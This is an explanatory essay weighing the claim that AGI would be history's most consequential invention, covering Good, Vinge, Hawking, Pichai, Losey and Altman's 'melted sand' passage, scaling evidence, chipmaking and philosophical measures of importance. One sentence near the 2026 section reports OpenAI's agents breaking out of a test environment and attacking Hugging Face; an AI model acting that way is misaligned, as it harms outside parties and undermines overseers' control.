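# Would Artificial General Intelligence Be the Most Consequential Invention in History? The Argument and Its Critics

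## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most earlier AI programs did one thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces. An AGI would do the work of a mathematician, a lawyer and a programmer, and would learn a new field much as a person does. A small community of researchers took up the goal in the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, and some of the world's largest companies now pursue it. The claim is that AGI, if anyone builds it, would be more important than every earlier invention. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has similarly written that turning melted sand into chips that run ever more capable AI may be the most consequential fact in history so far.

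Several different statements travel under this one heading. Evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for the next.

### Five statements and their wording

Ralph Losey, a retired attorney who writes about AI in legal practice, gives the plainest version of the claim in his essay *Artificial General Intelligence, If Attained, Will Be the Greatest Invention* (12 August 2024). He holds that a computer with AGI, "if ever created", will be the greatest invention in history, far more transformative than the printing press or the wheel.

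The statistician I. J. Good made a different claim six decades earlier. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He omitted this condition when he repeated the phrase in a sentence saying that the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

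*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, quotes both of Good's sentences. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the coming change on a par with "the rise of human life on Earth". He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. In his view, minds that ran such experiments even faster would have the same kind of advantage over humans that humans have over other animals. He said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030.

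The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Stephen Hawking* (2014) that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", and might also be the last unless people learn to avoid the risks. Hawking later made weaker claims. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* quotes him as saying at the launch of a research centre that AI "could be" the biggest event in the history of "our civilisation". On the same occasion, he ranked the rise of AI as equal to the industrial revolution.

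The best-known version probably comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) reports that he called AI "something more profound than electricity or fire" at Davos in January 2018. Android Authority reported a looser version from a television interview that month, in which he called AI more profound than, "I don't know, electricity or fire". He was still making the comparison in April 2023, when Fortune (2023) noted that he had been doing so for five years.

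### Where they part ways

Pichai was talking about AI, which his company was already building and selling. His claim was unconditional, though he added in 2023 that AI would one day be far more capable than anything yet seen. The other four statements concern a machine that did not exist when they were made. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever come can therefore still agree with Losey that it would be the greatest invention if it did. A disappointing chatbot is much stronger evidence against Pichai's claim than against Losey's.

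The statements also differ in what they compare. Calling AI the greatest invention ranks it only against other inventions. Hawking and colleagues made a larger claim, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, which also ranks it against wars, plagues, migrations and the fall of empires. If they are right, creating AI would have bigger effects than the creation of any other invention, but the greatest invention could still fall short of being the biggest event. Vinge's subject is wider still, because he thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He also doubted that a superhuman machine would be an invention in the usual sense, since he thought it would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

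"Greatest" can mean largest in effect or best for people, and an invention that ended humanity could be the greatest only in the first sense. Vinge clearly meant largest in effect, since he expected the human era to end and counted physical extinction among the possibilities. Hawking and his co-authors wrote of the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Pichai's comparison with fire also allows for harm, since he said that fire kills people too. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture Good gave at IBM in 1959, predicts either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. Six years later, Good opened his paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument about last inventions does not depend on which outcome follows.

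Good said that people need not invent anything after his machine, because its successors will do the inventing. He did not rank it above the wheel. Calling it the greatest invention on this basis means crediting the first machine with everything its successors produce. That may be fair, but older inventions should then be credited in the same way. Losey credits the printing press with having spurred the Scientific Revolution, so the press would deserve some of the credit for the work of every laboratory since, including the ones that build AI.

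### Losey's four reasons

Losey is the only one of the five who tries to defend the word "greatest" point by point.

Losey first claims that an AGI would solve problems in every field by analysing vast amounts of data and combining knowledge from many disciplines. His examples are climate change, pandemics and scarcity. He defines AGI as a system as capable as the best human minds in every field, which implies that it could work on all these problems but not that it would solve them. Some old problems persist because people disagree about who should pay, and Losey gives no reason to think that a more intelligent system would settle such disputes.

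His next reason is faster growth of knowledge and technology. AGI, he writes, "is expected to" bring exponential growth in science, and could do research at a pace no human scientist can imagine. He doesn't say who expects this or what would make the growth exponential rather than merely fast, though Good had already offered an explanation for the latter. This is the most promising of the four reasons because AGI, unlike the wheel, could help make the next invention.

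Losey next claims that AGI will enhance human abilities and improve lives, with personal tuition for every student, earlier diagnosis, cheap food and energy, and less poverty. He also says that AGI will automate mundane tasks and leave people free for creative and strategic ones. This conflicts with his definition of AGI as a system at least as capable as top human minds at all intellectual tasks, which must include the creative and strategic ones.

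Losey's last reason is social and ethical. AGI could distribute resources fairly, help countries resolve conflicts and follow ethical standards that people program into it. Losey makes these benefits conditional ("if managed responsibly", "with proper governance") but offers no argument that anyone will meet the conditions or knows how to. He also more or less expects AGI itself to help well-meaning people avoid its dangers, whereas Good treated such help as a condition.

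He compares AGI with four earlier inventions. He says the wheel revolutionised transport and industry, the printing press spread knowledge, electricity powered modern civilisation, and the internet connected the world. AGI, he says, will encompass the benefits of all four and surpass them, because it is an intelligent entity that keeps learning and improving. He uses no common measure, so a reader cannot tell how far AGI would surpass the others or what would count as falling short. "Encompass" is also an odd word to use of electricity, since an AGI would add to what electricity does and would need it to run.

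### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the terms. *Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. Good's ultraintelligent machine and the kind of mind Vinge had in view are both superintelligences. Their claims are therefore about something beyond AGI, and applying them to AGI requires the further premise that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. Vinge stated this premise openly. He thought that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a better one shortly afterwards.

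*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is defined by its effect, whatever kind of machine produces it. A collection of narrow systems might be transformative without including an AGI, and an AGI that was too expensive to run might not be transformative. The claim that transformative AI would rank among the greatest inventions is true by definition.

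A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Calling AI a general-purpose technology puts it in the same class as electricity, but not above it.

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes generality from level of intelligence, which people tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI by generality alone. He argues that predicting language takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By that definition,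 AGI arrived with language models, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in 2023.

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records, defines an AGI as a system on the market that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and must cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

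The meaning of Losey's sentence depends on the definition. Under the first, AGI has been on sale for several years, and anyone can compare its effects so far with those of electricity. Few people would say that a barely articulate chatbot has already had the larger effect, so defenders of the claim must appeal to what comes later. The second definition nearly guarantees large effects, since a firm could buy better-than-expert work in any office job at a bounded price. This makes it much easier to believe that AGI would be the greatest invention of all time if it were built, but such a system is also much harder to build. The median expert in the survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median year, if that happens, was 2050.

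Even this demanding version leaves out physical work, which the steam engine and the electric motor did change. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (Caporal, 2026), refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording does not mention cost, and people can disagree about what counts as "most". Losey's own standard, the level of the top minds in every field, is higher than either and begins to overlap with superintelligence.

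### Has it arrived?

Some prominent people say that AGI already exists. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, scoring 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

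Two veterans of the field, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, were unimpressed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach criticized its efficiency, arguing that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a human and should learn better from far less reading.

The argument intensified again on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Inc. Russia, the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed independent technical checks, and the proof had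 passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof.

Elon Musk responded that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said only that it was arriving soon and warned against treating it as inevitable, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi the same month that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. He gave no evidence, according to a Bulgarian report, Dir.bg's *Sam Altman claims that artificial intelligence is already smarter than the best scientists*.

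The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that an AGI would not have needed an exceptionally talented mathematician to guide it for months. This is a strong objection if AGI must be able to replace the professional, but it does not apply to Agüera y Arcas, who never required that. Even VentureBeat's enthusiastic *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) acknowledges that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

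Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected instead to Musk's use of "superintelligence". In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he asked what sort of superintelligence still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Other users replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. LeCun had also mentioned the billions of hours of driving data that the companies hold, which weakens the first reply. His example counts against claims of superintelligence, or of AGI if the term includes physical skill. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to drive.

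Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

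## What does the melted-sand passage argue?

Altman's remark about melted sand comes from *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay he posted on 23 September 2024, and his claim differs from Losey's. The essay never uses the term AGI. Altman (2024) writes that after thousands of years of scientific and technological progress, people have worked out how to melt sand, add some impurities, arrange it very precisely into computer chips, run energy through it, and end up with "systems capable of creating ...". He adds that this may turn out to be "the most consequential fact about all of history so ...".

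### What the "fact" is

The fact Altman describes is the whole sequence from accumulated knowledge to chips to AI. It includes most rival inventions, such as the wheel and the printing press, so it is hard to compare with them and easily outranks them. Getting from this passage to Losey's conclusion also requires showing that AI, the last step, matters more than the earlier ones, which Altman doesn't try to do here.

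The "systems" at the end of the chain are also ambiguous. If they are computers, Altman means that people now own machines on which they can build better and better AI, which was plainly true in 2024. If they are AI programs that build better AI themselves, the claim is much bigger, but it is hard to say this has already happened. Later in the same essay, Altman places that development "at some point further down the road". So he was describing something that had happened only if he meant computers, but much of the importance would come from AI that builds AI.

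Altman hedges the ranking. He calls the story of the sand "one narrow way to look at human history" and says only that it "may turn out" to be so consequential. This is sensible, since most of the consequences haven't happened yet. He hedges less later in the essay, where he writes that "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" and calls the future too bright for anyone to do it justice. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted this with the AI of that week, which still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to build.

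Altman also thinks superintelligence may arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is June 2038. "A few" is inexact, but 2030 to 2038 seems a fair range. He adds that it may take longer, so almost no date would prove him wrong. About 800 of the days had passed by the end of November 2026.

### From quartz to a trained model

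The sand is really quartz, which is silicon dioxide. Producers mostly dig it up as rock, because ordinary beach sand contains too many other minerals. They heat the quartz with carbon in an electric furnace at around 2,000°C to remove the oxygen. The remaining silicon is about 98 or 99% pure, which is enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips, because stray atoms change how silicon conducts electricity. Chemical plants therefore turn it into a liquid compound, distil the liquid, and turn the vapour back into solid silicon. The result is at least 99.9999999% pure, with no more than one foreign atom in a billion.

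Manufacturers then melt the silicon again, dip a small seed crystal into it, and slowly pull the seed upwards while turning it. The silicon freezes onto the seed as one large crystal, usually a cylinder 300 millimetres across. The manufacturers slice the cylinder into wafers less than a millimetre thick.

Very pure silicon conducts poorly, so after removing almost every foreign atom, manufacturers add a few chosen ones in particular places. These are the impurities Altman mentions. A phosphorus atom brings one more electron than the crystal needs for its bonds, and that electron can move. A boron atom brings one too few, which leaves a gap that can also move. A transistor is a switch that uses these treated regions. A voltage on a small strip, called the gate, controls whether current passes from one region to another.

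A factory makes billions of these switches at once by printing them with light. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, washes away part of the film, then etches or adds material in the gaps. It repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). In the process used for many recent AI chips, the closest lines are about 30 nanometres apart from centre to centre, so more than 2,000 would fit across a human hair. The industry calls this a "4-nanometre" process, but the name doesn't refer to an actual measurement on the chip.

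Nvidia's Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon that work as one. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company trained its model GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia's GB200 systems, which contain these processors.

A few transistors make a logic gate, such as one that outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. A few dozen gates can add two small numbers, and hundreds or thousands can multiply them. One Blackwell processor can do more than two quadrillion additions and multiplications a second at a precision common in training.

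A neural network needs an enormous amount of this arithmetic. It consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To run it, the computer multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function, and repeats the process through many layers. At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. In training, the computer takes a piece of text and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The computer then uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It nudges all the weights and repeats the process for trillions of tokens, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or chemistry.

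### The argument in steps

Altman never sets out his argument in order, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Knowledge compounds, because each generation builds on what earlier ones left.
2. Deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) gets predictably better with more computing power and data.
3. People will keep putting more resources into it.
4. The resulting AI will become good enough to help make better AI, and to speed up science generally.

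He concludes that superintelligence and "massive prosperity" lie ahead, which is why the sand may matter so much.

Compounding knowledge gives little support to the claim that AGI would be the most consequential invention in history, because it explains penicillin as well as it explains chips. Predictable improvement and growing resources support the forecast that AI will keep getting better, but they don't show that it would matter more than any other invention. Aircraft also got better for decades as people spent more on them. AI would be different because it would help make the next AI and the next scientific discovery.

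The argument also depends on the premise that more intelligence will produce large changes in the world outside the computer, which Altman only touches on. He comes closest to stating it when he pairs nearly limitless intelligence, which would produce ideas, with abundant energy, which would "make them happen". But carrying out a good idea for a power station also requires a site, a permit and people to build it.

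### How predictable is the improvement?

Evidence supports the scaling premise. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29%. The curve was very regular, but each further 11% cut takes ten times as much computing as the one before. Unless chips or methods improve, flat spending would soon bring very little improvement. Altman's premise about growing resources is therefore as important as his premise about scale.

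OpenAI has since published its own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most modern methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by how well they predict. His measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69 with the usual natural logarithm.

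The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the scores, which were measured on code that OpenAI kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that went with those scores. The third column here converts each score into the typical probability of the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw |
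|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small gains in prediction went with large differences in what the models could do, but only the prediction error follows a regular curve. Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have told beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, as Free Press Journal reports, and OpenAI doesn't know what to expect in the next range. Altman had written that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more computing and data make deep learning better at helping people solve hard problems, but that precision applies to the error. On this record, lower error will probably bring some useful new ability, but that prediction is less precise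 than a forecast of the error itself, and no point on the curve marks the arrival of superintelligence.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Over that time OpenAI's models improved mainly through what came after this first stage of training, including methods that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. So for more than a year after Altman's essay, better prediction was not the main source of progress. These methods also use a lot of computing power, so a broad version of the scaling premise still holds. Prediction began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's odd shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out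 data.

Altman's last premise, that AI helps to make better AI, has begun to come true, since OpenAI's newest models had meaningful design input from AI. But according to Free Press Journal, the company credits its steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

### Can it learn anything?

Altman's boldest technical claim is that humanity has found an algorithm that can "really, truly learn any distribution of data", or the rules that produce the data. In the same month, The Conversation, a site for articles by academics, published a critique that included the objection that deep learning learns only what can be learned from suitable data.

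An algorithm that can learn any pattern still needs examples of it. There are trillions of words of English prose to learn from, but there is no data on how an untested drug affects people until somebody gives it to patients, and a bigger computer doesn't change that. Plentiful data can also be unsuitable. Hospital records show who received a treatment and who recovered, but doctors choose treatments partly by how ill the patient is, so a model may learn the doctors' habits instead of what the treatment does.

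Defenders can reply that computers can produce some of the data themselves. Where a program can check an answer, as in chess or formal proof, a model can make many attempts and train on the ones that succeed. The results in mathematics considerably strengthen this reply. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to solve them, and the solutions could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them yet. These systems can therefore do more than repeat what people have already written.

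Mathematics is an unusually easy case, though, because checking a proof takes little time or money. Altman's list of future triumphs includes fixing the climate and founding a space colony. Tests for those projects can take years, and a failed one can be very expensive. The objection is fairly weak for proofs and code, and much stronger for anything people can learn only by experiment.

### What the sand story leaves out

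Silicon is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust, and the passage mostly omits the ingredients that are scarce. Millions of people wrote the text that language models learn from, usually without knowing it would be used that way. Others are paid to label examples and grade answers. TIME reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label violent and abusive text. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and a Taiwanese one, TSMC, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. All of this work also depends on universities, courts that enforce contracts, and governments that paid for much of the early research.

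OpenAI itself now gives a much longer list than sand and energy. In April 2026 it wrote that "the Intelligence Age will not arrive on its own" and that no single company can build the infrastructure. It named utilities, chipmakers, construction firms, investors, skilled trades and local communities among those it needs.

Altman's sentence mentions energy, but only as something to "run" through the chips. A year later, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) compared his company's planned power demand with that of New York City and San Diego combined. The Decoder reports that in another post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and called this extremely difficult. A gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts the generating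 capacity of the United States at 1,251 gigawatts, so a year of the factory's output would need about 4% of that amount. China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024.

Altman acknowledges some of this elsewhere in the essay, so it would be unfair to say he credits AI to clever engineers alone. He writes that people are more capable than their ancestors because "society itself is a form of advanced intelligence", and that earlier generations built the scaffolding that everyone now stands on. He also warns that without enough chips and energy, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich.

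If the complaint is about credit, it barely weakens Altman's ranking, because an achievement that needed all of society is no less consequential for that. It is a stronger objection to the forecast. The scaling premise needs resources to keep multiplying, and the more ingredients are required, the more places growth can stall. Altman concedes this when he warns about scarce computing.

His remark about society also counts against his argument in a way he doesn't discuss. If institutions and shared knowledge made people capable without any change in their brains, then raw intelligence was never their main limit. A very intelligent machine might add less than he expects until institutions adapt to it. He predicts that AI will improve institutions and shared knowledge too, but he gives no reason to think that courts and planning offices will get better as predictably as language models do.

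### How the claim has changed

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), published in June 2025, drops the sand image and some of the caution. It opens with the claims that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence. Altman writes that existing AI tools are already helping researchers make better ones, a "larval" form of what he had placed further in the future in 2024.

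As evidence that research is getting faster, Altman cites scientists who say they are two or three times more productive with AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't risen to match. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi quotes an AI model's answer that wages take years to catch up with such changes. That may be right, but the scientists' own reports are still the only evidence of the gain.

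The 2025 essay also touches on the missing supply chain. Altman imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and that those robots then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Human labour would then stop limiting growth, which would be a far larger change than better chatbots. He offers this as a supposition, and doesn't argue that such robots are near beyond saying that they "aren't that far off".

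Altman predicted a milder effect from this larger cause, writing that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. thezvi replied that people did all of that in 1000 BCE. By that test neither farming nor the steam engine changed anything important, so it is a poor test for someone who thinks he may be watching the most consequential fact in history. Altman did add that the decade would probably be wildly different from any earlier one in other very important ways.

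In 2026 Altman raised the claim again. In April OpenAI argued in a 13-page paper that superintelligence would require people to rethink everything from taxes to the length of the working day, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). In July Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, but Jackson pointed out that they were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could shut them down.

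The larger change came in the autumn. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that on 14 September Altman warned that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if power became concentrated in one person or company. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In it, they say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him.

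He hasn't withdrawn the ranking, and nobody would ask for such limits on a technology they thought unimportant. But he has changed his forecast. In 2024 he was confident that "we'll get there", and treated more computing power as the way to do it. He now wants developers to stop at agreed thresholds until they can show that their safeguards are good enough, with the limits loosening as safety methods improve. Even if the resources are available and the curve still holds, people could decide to wait. He and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

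## How can the importance of an invention be measured?

Losey ranked AGI above four earlier inventions without using a common measure. Several such measures exist, and they rank the same inventions differently.

The most obvious measure of an invention's importance is how much richer or healthier it made people. This works badly for old inventions. Farming let far more people live on the same land, but for thousands of years most of them were probably no better off than hunters, because the extra food fed a larger population. Early farming was a modest success at best by this measure, despite its enormous effect on population. Population growth is a misleading measure in other cases, though. The contraceptive pill changed the lives of hundreds of millions of women, but it would score negatively because it reduces births.

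Breadth of use is the number of people who use an invention, or the number of purposes it serves. It is part of what distinguishes general-purpose technologies such as electricity. But breadth does not measure how much an invention changes things. Billions of people use buttons, while armies have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet few people would call the button more important.

Persistence is how long an invention's effects last. Fire and the wheel rank high, partly because they've had the most time. AGI would start with no history, so a fair comparison would have to include the expected future effects of both AGI and the wheel. It's also unclear whether to measure how long the device lasts or how long people keep doing what it made possible. The telegraph lasted about 150 years as a device, but people still send messages instantly over long distances, which it made routine.

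Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the invention, or if it had come later. It is the hardest of these measures to estimate, and it can change the ranking of inventions the most.

### Making a difference to value

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that a thing is important to the degree that it changes the total intrinsic value in some domain, compared with other things in that domain. Intrinsic value is whatever is good or bad in itself, such as happiness or suffering, rather than as a means to something else. On this view, most of these measures, including living standards, population and breadth of use, matter because they affect total intrinsic value. Changes for the worse also count, and Hitler is one of Kahane's examples.

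Kahane argues against the idea that importance is sheer causal power. He imagines a device that lets people alter the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Its physical effects would be vast, but they would make nothing better or worse, so he thinks it would give humanity no importance worth having. By the same reasoning, AI's use of gigawatts of electricity isn't evidence of its importance unless that use changes something that matters.

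Kahane also denies that importance requires causal effects. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work after he died, but Brod refused. Kahane thinks that if Brod had complied, Kafka would have been less important but still an extraordinarily important literary figure. This is plausible for novels but less so for inventions, which people value almost entirely for what they do. If the builders of an AGI switched it off and never told anyone about it, it would be remarkable but hardly the most consequential invention in history.

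Importance also depends on how something compares with its rivals. Kahane points out that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same. Proving that AGI would have huge effects therefore wouldn't be enough to show that it would be the greatest invention. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019), a philosophy paper, explores the view that a thing's importance depends on its share of all the value in the world. If AGI led to a great many valuable new things, the wheel would become less important by this standard, even though it did as much good as before.

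Kahane allows "difference" to mean either the value a thing brings about in the actual world or the value that would have been missing without it. These can differ greatly for an invention that someone else was about to make.

### Two units or a thousand

Suppose an invention provides 1 unit of value a year, and people use it for 1,000 years. If its inventor had failed, someone else would have made the same thing two years later. The invention is worth 1,000 units compared with a world that never gets it, but only 2 units compared with a world that gets it two years later.

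MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula for cases like this. They take some feature of the world, such as people having a certain technology, and an event that helps to bring it about. *V* is the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and *T* is how long the feature lasts. Δ*V* and Δ*T* are the changes that the event makes to *V* and *T*, relative to some alternative. Then:

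- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*, the value per year of the extra time
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*, the share of the duration that depends on the event

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives Δ*V*, the value the event adds. In the example, Δ*V* and Δ*T* are both 2 and *T* is 1,000, so significance is 1, persistence is 1,000 and contingency is 0.002. Their product is 2. If nobody else would ever have made the invention, contingency would be 1 and the product would be 1,000. Because the factors multiply, an invention can transform daily life for a thousand years and still add very little value if someone else would soon have made it.

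Both figures are correct, but the 2 is useful for deciding whether to fund the inventor, and the 1,000 for ranking inventions. A ranking should also compare the wheel and the printing press with worlds that never had them. It would be unfair to compare AGI with a world that never builds it, but the telephone with a world that gets it from Bell's rival. The formula doesn't prevent this, because its users choose the alternative.

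The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), suggests that a discovery moves the arrival of information from a later time to an earlier one, so the discovery is worth less than the information itself. This lowers the value of human work done shortly before AGI. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2026 that a machine would have proved in 2031, people get the theorem five years earlier. The same reasoning also lowers the value of AGI. People hope that AGI will find cures for diseases, but human scientists might eventually have found many of those cures. For these, AGI's contribution would be the years it saved, which could still be a great many.

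Even a short delay can sometimes lose much of an invention's value. MacAskill and colleagues use an example in which the value of a feature doubles each period, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, for a total of 15. Suppose this growth begins only when the invention arrives. A delay of one period would then give 0, 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7. The world would lose only a quarter of the time but more than half of the value. MacAskill and colleagues also offer an alternative definition of contingency as Δ*V* / *V*, the share of the value that depends on the event. This fits the example better, giving a contingency of 8/15 instead of 1/4. If the benefits of AGI compound, getting it a few years sooner could matter a great deal.

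Getting AGI sooner would also matter to anyone who would otherwise die waiting for it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers the interests of particular people rather than the size of the whole future, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

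### Would someone else have invented it?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Five men had claims to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. In a passage that the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes, Ogburn and Thomas ask whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggesting that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

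The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions are often accidents. The computer chip fits this pattern. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, according to a passage by the writer Brian Potter that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes.

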